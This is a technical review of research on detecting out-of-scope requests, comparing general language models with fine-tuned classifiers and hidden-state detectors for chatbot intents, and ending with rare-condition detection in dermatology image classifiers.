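Arora and colleagues tested seven Claude and Mistral models on messages from the three HINT3 chatbots and on three internal shopping datasets at Amazon. Their small classifier was SetFit, a sentence encoder that developers can fine-tune with few examples. They also trained a version of SetFit with artificial out-of-scope requests, which they made by deleting or scrambling the keywords in real requests. For example, "Looking for a gaming laptop" could become "looking for a".

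The general models received more help than ChatGPT had. For each request, the prompt included a description of every intent, the most similar training examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers replaced the intents' names with random numbers so that the models couldn't rely on the names' meanings.

The table shows average out-of-scope recall for the two best general models and both versions of SetFit.

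| Model | HINT3 chatbots | Shopping datasets | All six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| SetFit with artificial out-of-scope requests | 65% | 33% | 49% |
| SetFit | 55% | 21% | 38% |

Mistral Large's overall lead of 15 percentage points over the improved SetFit came almost entirely from the shopping data. On the HINT3 chatbots the two scored nearly the same, and on the gaming chatbot plain SetFit caught 80% of out-of-scope requests, more than any general model. Of the other five general models, only Claude 2 had a higher average across the six datasets than the improved SetFit, at 58%.

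SetFit's worst results were on two shopping datasets in which only about a tenth of requests were out-of-scope. The improved version caught 15% of the out-of-scope requests in one and none in the other. Arora and colleagues report recall at the setting with the best F1, which may explain part of this low recall, because F1 gives little reason to reject requests when few are out-of-scope. One of these datasets also came from a different source than the training requests, and even the best general model caught only 27% of its out-of-scope requests.

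Arora and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to find out what makes a list of intents difficult. They wrote requests for 20 narrow intents about laptops, ten for recommending a product ("show laptop with 8gb RAM") and ten for checking one ("does this laptop have 8gb RAM"). They made broader intents by merging up to five narrow ones from the same group, varied the number of intents on the list, and ran each setting on ten randomly created datasets.

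The general models became worse at separating in-scope from out-of-scope requests as the intents became broader or more numerous. SetFit declined much less. Broader intents hardly affected the general models' in-scope accuracy, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem.

One possible reason is that a broad intent in a real system rarely covers everything its description suggests. A shop's recommendation intent might cover memory, price and customer reviews but not delivery dates. A general model could reasonably assign a request for "laptops that can be delivered within the next week" to that intent, even though the shop's system doesn't support it.

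The experiment measures how much each model's AUROC changed, but the AUROC values aren't comparable between the two kinds of model. SetFit gave a confidence score for every request, whereas the general models only accepted or rejected each one. With yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of out-of-scope recall and the share of in-scope requests accepted. A model that catches 64% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 10% of in-scope ones gets (0.64 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.77, however well it might have ranked the requests by confidence.

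Arora and colleagues recommend narrow intents and short intent lists. These goals conflict for a system with a fixed job, because splitting a broad intent into narrow ones makes the list longer.

### A newer general model against RoBERTa

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller general models. It tested both on CLINC150's test set of 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. Claude received only the intent names and the option to answer that a request was out-of-scope. RoBERTa was trained on 100 requests per intent, plus 250 out-of-scope requests as an extra class.

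Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that developers should favour a large general model where out-of-scope requests are a safety concern. They don't give the precision of either model, but it follows from recall $R$ and F1 score $F$:

$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F}$$

Claude's out-of-scope recall is 0.850 × 0.856 / (1.712 − 0.850), or about 84%, and RoBERTa's is about 98%. The number of in-scope requests mistakenly rejected follows from the precision, and the remaining in-scope errors must be wrong intents.

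| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Out-of-scope recall | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Out-of-scope F1 | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Precision (calculated) | 84% | 98% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected (calculated) | 158 (3.5%) | 11 (0.2%) |
| In-scope requests given a wrong intent (calculated) | 328 (7.3%) | 169 (3.8%) |

RoBERTa therefore needed much stronger evidence to reject a request. It rejected only when "out-of-scope" was its most likely label, and Rodrigues and Vas didn't tune a threshold. The two models made different trade-offs, so the results don't show which is better at ranking requests by how in-scope they are. In 2019 tests by Larson and colleagues, BERT had almost the same recall, 59.2%, when trained with an extra out-of-scope class and 250 out-of-scope examples, so the setup may explain RoBERTa's result better than any limit on what small models can do.

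Which system makes fewer mistakes also depends on the share of requests that are out-of-scope. In this test the share was 18%. Claude gave 472 wrong answers and RoBERTa gave 588, counting missed out-of-scope requests and wrong intents. If the share were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, Claude would give about 76 wrong answers per 1,000 requests and RoBERTa about 57. The two would be equal at about 11%. Below that, RoBERTa would give fewer wrong answers and turn away fewer customers by mistake, even with its untuned setting.

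### Which kind of model ranks requests better?

Rafe and Das (2026) provide the missing comparison of rankings in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They gave small classifiers and open general models the same 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. Every model had to choose one of the 150 intents, with no "none" option, and its confidence in that choice was used as the score.

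The researchers measured the general models' confidence in two ways. They had the model write a probability for each option in its reply, and they calculated how likely the model was to produce each option's identifier as its next output.

| Model | In-scope accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 0.989 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 0.975 |
| Simple classifier on embeddings from a small encoder | 94.8% | 0.955 |
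| Qwen3.6-27B, calculated probabilities | 91.2% | 0.932 |
| Gemma-4-31B, written probabilities | 94.2% | 0.925 |
| Gemma-4-31B, calculated probabilities | 94.0% | 0.902 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written after reasoning | 92.8% | 0.879 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written probabilities | 68.3% | 0.649 |

All three trained classifiers ranked the requests better than any general model did. DeBERTa, which has under half a billion parameters, put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7% for the best general-model result. Gemma's in-scope accuracy was nearly as high as DeBERTa's, so its weaker ranking didn't come from a broad failure to recognise intents.

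The lowest figure for Qwen is partly due to a formatting problem. In 160 of its 600 in-scope replies, the model copied each option's description along with its identifier, and the software couldn't read the result. Rafe and Das scored these replies as if every option were equally likely. Accepting the replies would have raised in-scope accuracy from 68.3% to 90.7%.

The rankings allow a rough estimate of how a tuned classifier would compare with Claude Haiku 4.5, assuming that the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope requests both follow normal distributions with the same variance. At Claude's false rejection rate of 3.5%, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.975 would catch about 83% of out-of-scope requests, and one with an AUROC of 0.989 would catch about 92%, compared with Claude's 85.6%. RoBERTa's deficit of 27 percentage points would therefore probably shrink a great deal, and might disappear,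 at the same false rejection rate.

This estimate may not hold for every general model. Rafe and Das tested open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and stronger commercial ones may rank requests better. A model might also do better when it can answer "none" directly than when it has to choose an intent and report its confidence. And CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are mostly far from any one company's business, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well models reject requests closer to it.

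### A stronger model or a weaker opponent?

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) described the published findings on general and fine-tuned models as contradictory. The findings conflict partly because general models improved quickly and partly because researchers compared them with small classifiers of very different quality.

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model in 2024, on near out-of-scope requests by hiding half the intents in each dataset. For their small classifier, they trained only the layers on top of a fixed encoder. The classifier rejected any request when its top probability was below 0.9. The table compares out-of-scope recall in their tests with the earlier results.

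| Model | BANKING77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT, no examples (Wang and colleagues) | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, no examples (Sali and Toraman) | 66% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent (Sali and Toraman) | 55% | 87% |
| Small classifier with a fixed encoder (Sali and Toraman) | 43% | 56% |
| Trained contrastive encoders (Wang and colleagues) | 67–85% | 80–92% |

GPT-4o caught more than twice as many out-of-scope requests as ChatGPT and easily beat the small classifier in the same study. But its recall was about the same as that of the weaker contrastive encoders in the earlier study. Differences of a few points mean little, because the two studies held out different random sets of intents and recall doesn't count false rejections. Still, GPT-4o would have compared much less favorably with the better encoders.

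The 0.9 threshold also had very different effects on different datasets. On CLINC150, which has 100 training requests per intent, the small classifier caught 56% of out-of-scope requests. On three datasets from real banking, insurance and telecommunications systems, with about 5 to 10 training requests per intent, it caught 82 to 86%. In two of the three, that was more than GPT-4o caught with or without examples. The classifier was probably less confident after so little training, so the same threshold rejected far more requests. Its average F1 for supported intents was also much lower on these three datasets (66% to 75%) than on the public ones.

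Newer models still perform worse when the list of supported intents is long, though the drop is smaller than it was for ChatGPT. When Sali and Toraman increased the number of supported intents in CLINC150 from 37 to 112, GPT-4o's recall without examples fell from 87% to 79%. On the insurance data, its recall with examples fell from 88% to 64% when the number of intents rose from 17 to 51.

A fairer comparison gave a closer result. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compared four open general models with three small classifiers trained on only five examples per intent. They tuned the classifiers' thresholds on validation data that included other hidden intents. The general models saw the five labelled examples most similar to the new request instead of the full list. The two groups performed similarly overall, although results varied widely between individual models.

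However, the general models and the small classifiers made different mistakes. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote within each group on requests with hidden intents. The general models caught 42% of these requests and the small classifiers caught 38%, but 61% were caught by at least one of the two groups. The general models had a clearer advantage on in-scope requests, with 93% correct compared with 86%.

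Grote and colleagues also found that a prompt can set a rough threshold for rejection. Telling a model to answer "unknown" if unsure led to fewer rejections, but a larger share of them were correct. Asking in a separate question whether the request was an outlier caught more out-of-scope requests but turned away more in-scope ones. A developer can make the same trade-off with a general model as with a small classifier, but only in large, unpredictable steps.

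The public datasets may also favour general models. CLINC150 and BANKING77 have been online since 2019 and 2020, and Grote and colleagues note that nobody outside the developers knows whether the models trained on them. A model that was trained on the labelled requests isn't relying on the intents' names alone.

### When a name doesn't define the scope

A general model given only the names of intents has to guess which requests each intent covers. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) examined this problem across 46 test sets. They compared the method in each test set's original paper with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text.

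One test used Sali and Toraman's version of CLINC150 with half the intents hidden. Without examples, Jev had an average F1 of 86.0 across the supported intents and the out-of-scope label, compared with 83.7 for GPT-4o. With ten examples per intent, GPT-4o reached 91.3, so adding examples raised F1 more than switching to the newer Jev did.

Jev did worse than the original method on 34 of the 46 test sets. In 18 of these, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the gap mainly to a rule that the human labellers followed but the label's name doesn't mention. In one set of hateful posts, the labellers used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the labellers had given it to 150.

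The same difficulty is likely to affect near out-of-scope requests. General knowledge helps a model work out what "card delivery" usually means, but each bank decides whether its own intent includes replacement cards sent abroad. A small classifier can learn many such decisions from labelled examples, while a developer who uses a prompt has to write them out.

### When there are few labelled requests

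Small classifiers do well in these comparisons largely because they are trained on thousands of labelled requests. Without such labels, large models do better. Rafe and Das also tested a version of DeBERTa that compares a request with each intent's description but was not trained on the intents. Its AUROC was 0.619 and its in-scope accuracy was 50.7%, far below Gemma's.

To test what happens when a company launches a new application, Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents into two halves and trained RoBERTa on one. It was 96.8% accurate on that half and 0% on the other, because it couldn't produce a label it had never learned. Claude, given each half's list of intents when tested on it, was about 94% accurate on both.

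The 0% is a result of giving a classifier a fixed set of outputs, and it applies only to classifiers designed that way. A system that compares embeddings can add an intent as soon as it has a few examples. In another test by Rodrigues and Vas, such a system, given five examples per intent, classified 64% of all CLINC150 test requests correctly, including out-of-scope ones. Claude classified 88.5% correctly with no examples.

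General models also need to be fairly capable before they can replace a classifier. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Given the full list of intents and no examples, the models averaged 47% accuracy on CLINC150 and 39% on BANKING77. The tests included no out-of-scope requests, but a model that misclassifies half of the supported requests is a poor choice for either identifying intents or rejecting out-of-scope requests.

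A capable general model is slower and costs more to run. In Rodrigues and Vas's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, and one in twenty Haiku requests took longer than 1.8 seconds. Haiku cost about $0.25 per 1,000 requests. A company with modest traffic could easily afford that, so the delay may matter more, particularly for a voice assistant.

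A company could try to get the benefits of both kinds of model by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Good evidence on whether the student also learns to reject out-of-scope requests is hard to find. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that sorts requests into 60 types of task. The teacher is a larger classifier that scores a request against each type's name, not a general model that writes text.

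The deployed student agreed with its teacher on 76.5% of 200 test requests. On 300 handwritten requests, agreement fell to 39%, although those requests were probably in the student's training data. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in phrasing. They didn't test out-of-scope requests, and the student can only output one of the 60 types.

They also identify a training mistake that could make rejection harder. To save time, the teacher can score only the most likely types for each request. If developers then record zero for the others, the student learns to be too confident, because the teacher never ruled those types out. A detector that relies on low confidence to spot out-of-scope requests would then have a weaker signal.

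## Do a large model's internal states reveal more than its answers?

A general model's internal states, the numbers it computes from a request before replying, can show that the request is out-of-scope even when the model would go on to choose a supported intent. In models not fine-tuned for the task, these states can separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests much better than the probabilities the model gives to the intents' names. But fine-tuning removes most of that advantage. The highest published scores come from a detector trained on out-of-scope examples.

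A company needs access to a model's internals to use these methods. Open-weight models allow this, but commercial models offered over the internet generally don't.

### How to read a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so detectors often use the last token's state, which can reflect the whole request.

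A distance detector stores the hidden states of known in-scope requests and measures how far a new request's state is from them, with the same formulas as for small models. A linear readout (or probe) instead learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, using both in-scope and out-of-scope examples. For a hidden state $z$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the score is

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z + b)}}.$$

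Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the readout learned weights of 1.5 and -2 and a constant of 0.5. A request with hidden state (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so it looks out-of-scope. A request with hidden state (0.5, 2) has a sum of -2.75 and a score of 0.06.

The system can compute either kind of score as soon as the model has read the request, so it can reject the request without generating any text.

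### Distances in the LLaMA models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, posted in 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA model without fine-tuning. In the far test, posts from online discussion groups were in-scope and text from other datasets was out-of-scope. In the near test, half of CLINC150's banking intents were in-scope and the other half out-of-scope. The table gives AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the last token's hidden state and for softmax confidence.

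| Parameters | Far, distance | Far, softmax | Near, distance | Near, softmax |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion | 0.997 | 0.441 | 0.896 | 0.720 |
| 13 billion | 0.996 | 0.622 | 0.905 | 0.739 |
| 30 billion | 0.995 | 0.533 | 0.895 | 0.733 |
| 65 billion | 1.000 | 0.616 | 0.951 | 0.823 |

Distance-based detection was almost perfect on far out-of-scope text at every model size. Liu and colleagues conclude that detection of near out-of-scope text improves with size, but on the banking requests the three smaller models scored about the same and only the largest did clearly better. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-scope requests, the smallest model accepted 57% of the near out-of-scope requests and the largest accepted 26%.

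The softmax score is a poor proxy for the model's answers because it uses the probability of the first token of each intent's name, and a model without fine-tuning often doesn't produce those names at all. A fairer comparison would be with a prompt that lists the intents and allows "unknown", which this study didn't test.

Developers who compress a model to save memory should retest the detector afterwards. Storing LLaMA 7B's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the AUROC for distance from 0.991 to 0.955 when sentences from film reviews were the in-scope inputs.

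### What fine-tuning changes

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to write the name of the correct intent, which they call generative fine-tuning. The usual alternative, discriminative fine-tuning, replaces the model's output layer with a classifier. On the banking requests, generative fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.958 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.720 to 0.936 for softmax. The gap between the two methods shrank from 0.18 to 0.02, so most of the information previously available only in the hidden states now affected the answer probabilities too.

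Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning made RoBERTa worse at detecting text from other sources. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when they fine-tuned LLaMA with a classifier, but it was much smaller when they used generative fine-tuning. After generative fine-tuning, the in-scope classes still formed separate clusters, and out-of-scope text stayed away from them. Training for too long could still harm detection, especially with softmax and energy scores.

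Cosine distance worked even with one training request per intent, with an AUROC of 0.905 on the banking requests. Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing in that setting, because one example can't show how an intent's requests vary. Liu and colleagues attribute cosine distance's success to LLaMA's hidden states pointing in many directions. Pairs of its states for banking requests have an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.999 for RoBERTa. But similar directions don't always prevent detection. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.998 when discussion-group posts were in scope, the same as LLaMA 7B's.

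On near banking requests, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B had a softmax AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.670 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. That RoBERTa score looks low. In a similar banking test by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, RoBERTa caught 78% of near requests and wrongly rejected about 15% of in-scope ones, after training on only five examples per intent. Those rates suggest an AUROC of at least 0.82. The two studies held out different intents, but LLaMA's true advantage is probably smaller than the published one.

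How well outputs compete with hidden states also depends on the task. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested one model trained to summarise BBC news and another trained to translate English into French. For the summariser, Mahalanobis distance on the input's hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.88, while perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is according to the model, had 0.64. For the translator, the two scored about the same, at 0.71 and 0.72. They explain that a sentence has few good translations, so an improbable one is a warning sign, but an article has many good summaries. Choosing an intent is more like translation in this respect, which may be why softmax did so well after fine-tuning.

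Both distance scores average the hidden states over all tokens, which can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose every in-scope text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (-1, -1), and every out-of-scope text has one at (1, -1) and one at (-1, 1). Every text then averages to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups. Hofmann and colleagues' detector learns how much weight to give each token. It raised the mean AUROC to 0.99 for the summariser but only to 0.75 for the translator.

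### Combining the answer with the hidden state

Arora and colleagues use the model's answer to decide which hidden states to compare. They first store the hidden state of the last prompt token for every training request. When a new request arrives, the model chooses the best match among the supported intents, without the option of answering "out-of-scope". The system then measures the average cosine similarity between the new request's hidden state and those of the training requests for that intent, and rejects the request if the similarity is too low. The model therefore doesn't have to determine whether any intent in a long list fits the request.

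They tested this with Mistral-7B on the three HINT3 chatbots. The baseline is the same model with "out-of-scope" as an option in its prompt.

| Chatbot | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy | Break-even out-of-scope share (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mattresses | 46.5% → 71.5% | 84.2% → 76.7% | 23% |
| Supplements | 37.6% → 78.2% | 86.3% → 73.6% | 24% |
| Gaming | 20.5% → 95.0% | 68.9% → 41.1% | 27% |

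Recall rose on all three test sets, but in-scope accuracy fell, dropping to 41% for the gaming bot. The last column gives the share of out-of-scope requests at which overall accuracy would stay the same. All three test sets had a higher share than that, so their overall accuracy improved. A bank with 5% out-of-scope traffic would lose accuracy at these settings and would need a more lenient threshold, which would also reduce the gain in recall.

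The method still raised the average F1 of Mistral-7B, a small general model, from 0.57 to 0.75 on the three bots. That is about level with Claude 3 Haiku, which scored best on these bots among the other general models in the study. The second step added about 300 milliseconds per request.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own text can also use the original as a reference. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, calculate the probability that each version gives to the request itself and take the ratio:

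$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high ratio means that fine-tuning lowered the request's probability or raised it only a little. The ratio approximates $g(x)$ from the second section, using the base model's distribution over ordinary language in place of the distribution of out-of-scope traffic. It uses output probabilities instead of hidden states, but these are probabilities of the user's words, so the system can usually compute them before the model answers.

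The fine-tuned model's probability is a poor score by itself because every extra token makes a text less probable. Suppose it gives a long question about a card a probability of $10^{-40}$ and a short question about sports $10^{-12}$. By this score, the sports question looks far more familiar. If the base model gives them $10^{-55}$ and $10^{-11}$, dividing these by the fine-tuned model's probabilities gives $10^{-15}$ and 10, and the higher ratio clearly marks the sports question as out of scope.

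The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on discussion-group posts and tested it on much shorter sentences from film reviews. Probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

The method needs no intent labels, but labels can help a lot when there are many intents. On CLINC150, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.982 for an earlier method that uses the labels and measures Mahalanobis distance in a small encoder. On a voice-assistant dataset with only five supported intents, the ratio did slightly better than the earlier method, at 0.993 versus 0.978.

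The ratio can also fail on short questions. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.13 for detecting general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer first. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model did a needless calculation and answered "30". Using the ratio for the answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 0.75. But for a legal model, this method often rated in-scope questions as more likely to be out of scope than questions that actually were, and the ratio for the answer alone worked best. Generating an answer first also means that the system can't reject requests early.

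The method in *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) also requires generated answers. It switches off a medical model's most active neurons, five at a time, until the meaning of the model's answer changes. An answer to an in-scope question is expected to keep its meaning with more neurons switched off. Combining results from three layers gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 for medical questions outside each model's specialty. One request can require more than a dozen extra answers, and another language model has to compare each with the original. Multiple-choice answers also changed more easily than others, so the method may partly detect the format of a question.

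Some of the gains over simpler scores are hard to explain. In one test, replacing the raw score from a single layer with its rank among calibration requests raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. Ranking preserves the order of the scores, so it should have made almost no difference.

### A trained gate: SCOPE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, train a linear readout on the last token's hidden state and leave the language model unchanged. Their method has four steps:

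1. Fit a readout at every layer, using in-scope examples and some out-of-scope examples. Choose the layer with the best AUROC on other examples from the same out-of-scope source.
2. Fix the readout at that layer and use its output as the score.
3. Set the threshold by conformal calibration on separate in-scope requests, with a 5% budget for false rejections.
4. Run a sequential test on new traffic to check whether the gate rejects more than in-scope traffic alone would explain.

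The fourth step keeps a running total of evidence, $E$, which starts at 1. After each request, the system multiplies $E$ by

$$\frac{p_1}{\varepsilon} \text{ if the gate rejects it, or } \frac{1-p_1}{1-\varepsilon} \text{ if the gate accepts it.}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rejection rate for in-scope traffic, and $p_1$ is a higher rate that the developers choose in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (ignoring a small correction for the size of the calibration set) and $p_1 = 0.30$, each rejection multiplies $E$ by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. Three rejections in a row multiply $E$ by 216. If the gate's chance of rejecting each request never exceeds 5%, the probability that $E$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. Developers can therefore check $E$ after every request without increasing the risk of a false alarm. They can use the test to detect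 an unusual stream of traffic, but not to identify which rejected requests are out-of-scope.

The gate adds little delay. It increased the time Llama 2 7B took to read a request from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

The next table gives the AUROC of each score with Llama 2 7B. The column headings name the in-scope data. The directional readout is a simpler version that uses only the direction from the average in-scope state to the average out-of-scope state.

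| Score | Film reviews | Discussion groups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | BANKING77 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Softmax | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Energy | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.418 |
| Directional readout | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Linear readout | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

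The linear readout has a large lead on BANKING77, but unlike the first four scores, it learned from out-of-scope examples. It also used the best layer, while those scores used the final layer or the outputs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes from choosing a better layer. Out-of-scope examples alone weren't enough to ensure a high score, since the directional readout also had them and scored only 0.700 on BANKING77.

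The BANKING77 figure also conflicts with other results in the same paper. In a later test with 38 BANKING77 intents in-scope and 39 out-of-scope, the linear readout had an AUROC of 0.45, worse than guessing, and caught 4% of out-of-scope requests. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70 in that test. Yet in a separate test of the threshold, the readout caught 94% of out-of-scope banking requests. Li and colleagues don't reconcile these figures. The paper lists banking requests as the readout's training source, which seems to rule out one plausible explanation, that the readout failed because it was trained on very different out-of-scope text. Until someone explains the difference, 0.958 is weak evidence that the gate can recognise near out-of-scope requests.

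Trained readouts depend on the examples used to train them. When Li and colleagues trained one to separate discussion-group posts from short factual questions, then tested it on sentence pairs, its average AUROC was 0.75 and it caught 40% of the pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in readouts trained to recognise high-stakes conversations, whose scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. Readouts that used only the last token did worst.

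Distance scores have the opposite problem, because they can reject supported requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 supported banking requests without changing their intent. Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them at the calibrated threshold, while the linear readout rejected 13%. The 5% limit on false rejections doesn't hold when customers phrase a supported request in a new way.

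Untrained scores also perform differently across studies. On CLINC150 banking requests, softmax beat Mahalanobis distance in the SCOPE table, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse with the original LLaMA 7B. Cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.53 in one study and 0.89 in the other. The studies used different models and test splits, but a developer still can't assume that a distance score will work as well as it did in a published test.

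### Following features from layer to layer

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) study how hidden states change between layers, using only in-scope examples. They pass each state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts it into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as financial transactions.

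At each layer, the method averages the features over the request's tokens, discards those common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts how often each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next among in-scope examples. These counts give a probability $p(j \mid i)$ that feature $j$ follows feature $i$. The score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A familiar pair with a probability of 0.2 contributes 1.6, and a rare one with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2, so a high score means the request is unusual.

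They tested two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and compared the method with the likelihood ratio. The table gives AUROC, and each of the first two rows is an average over four tests.

| Test | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Far text, with discussion-group posts in-scope | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| News, with one of four topics in-scope | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
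| Voice assistant, with two of seven intents hidden | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The transitions worked best on news topics, where they beat the ratio by a wide margin. They were weakest on CLINC150, where the smaller model had a false alarm rate of 83% at 95% recall. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse for 150 specific intents, which makes many different requests produce similar transitions. They cite the larger model's better result as support, but that model did worse than the smaller one on both the news and voice-assistant tests. A general shortage of capacity in the smaller model therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

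The method's features also have readable labels, which could help developers understand a mistake. When business news was in-scope, one article labelled as technology news got a low score. The mistake was reasonable, because the article reported a computer maker's quarterly loss and the listed transitions involved acquisitions and financial reporting. But the method lists each article's least probable transitions, which raise the score, so they can't explain why this one was low.

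## Do image classifiers recognise pictures they were not built for?

An image classifier with a fixed list of labels has the same problem as an intent classifier, because it assigns one of those labels to every picture. In medicine, this can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A classifier of skin conditions may receive a picture of a disease missing from its list, or of something other than skin. A picture of a listed disease taken with a new camera is still in scope, because the same diagnoses apply.

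Some findings from text carry over to images. Pictures far outside a classifier's scope are usually easy to reject, those just outside it are hard, and pretraining helps. But image detectors often respond more strongly to a change of equipment than to a new disease.

### Rare skin conditions

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as in-scope and the other 199 as out-of-scope. The out-of-scope conditions were individually rare but together made up 22% of cases.

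The researchers split the rare conditions into separate groups of 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing, so the classifier was never tested on a rare condition it had trained on. This avoids the inflated scores that Qian and colleagues found for text when the training and test queries shared hidden intents.

A single "none of these" class would have to cover 68 quite different diseases. Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare training condition its own output and added up their probabilities to get the out-of-scope score:

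$$p(\text{out}\mid x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rare}} p(c\mid x)$$

They trained the classifier with a hierarchical outlier loss, $L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$. $L_{\text{fine}}$ is the negative log of the probability assigned to the correct condition. $L_{\text{coarse}}$ is the negative log of the total probability assigned to the correct group, common or rare.

Suppose a new disease gets probabilities of 0.40 for eczema, 0.05 for acne, and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 for three rare training conditions. Eczema is the most likely label, but the rare conditions total 0.55, so the score still suggests that the case is out of scope. The coarse loss rewards a high total even when the classifier can't identify the specific rare condition.

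| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One "none of these" class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition, no coarse loss | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |
| Five varied models with the hierarchical loss | 0.830 | 76.3% |

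Most of the gain over a single "none of these" class came from giving each rare condition its own class. Training on a larger number of rare conditions also helped. The AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with all 68, and was still rising at that point. The number of rare training cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of conditions or the number of cases mattered more.

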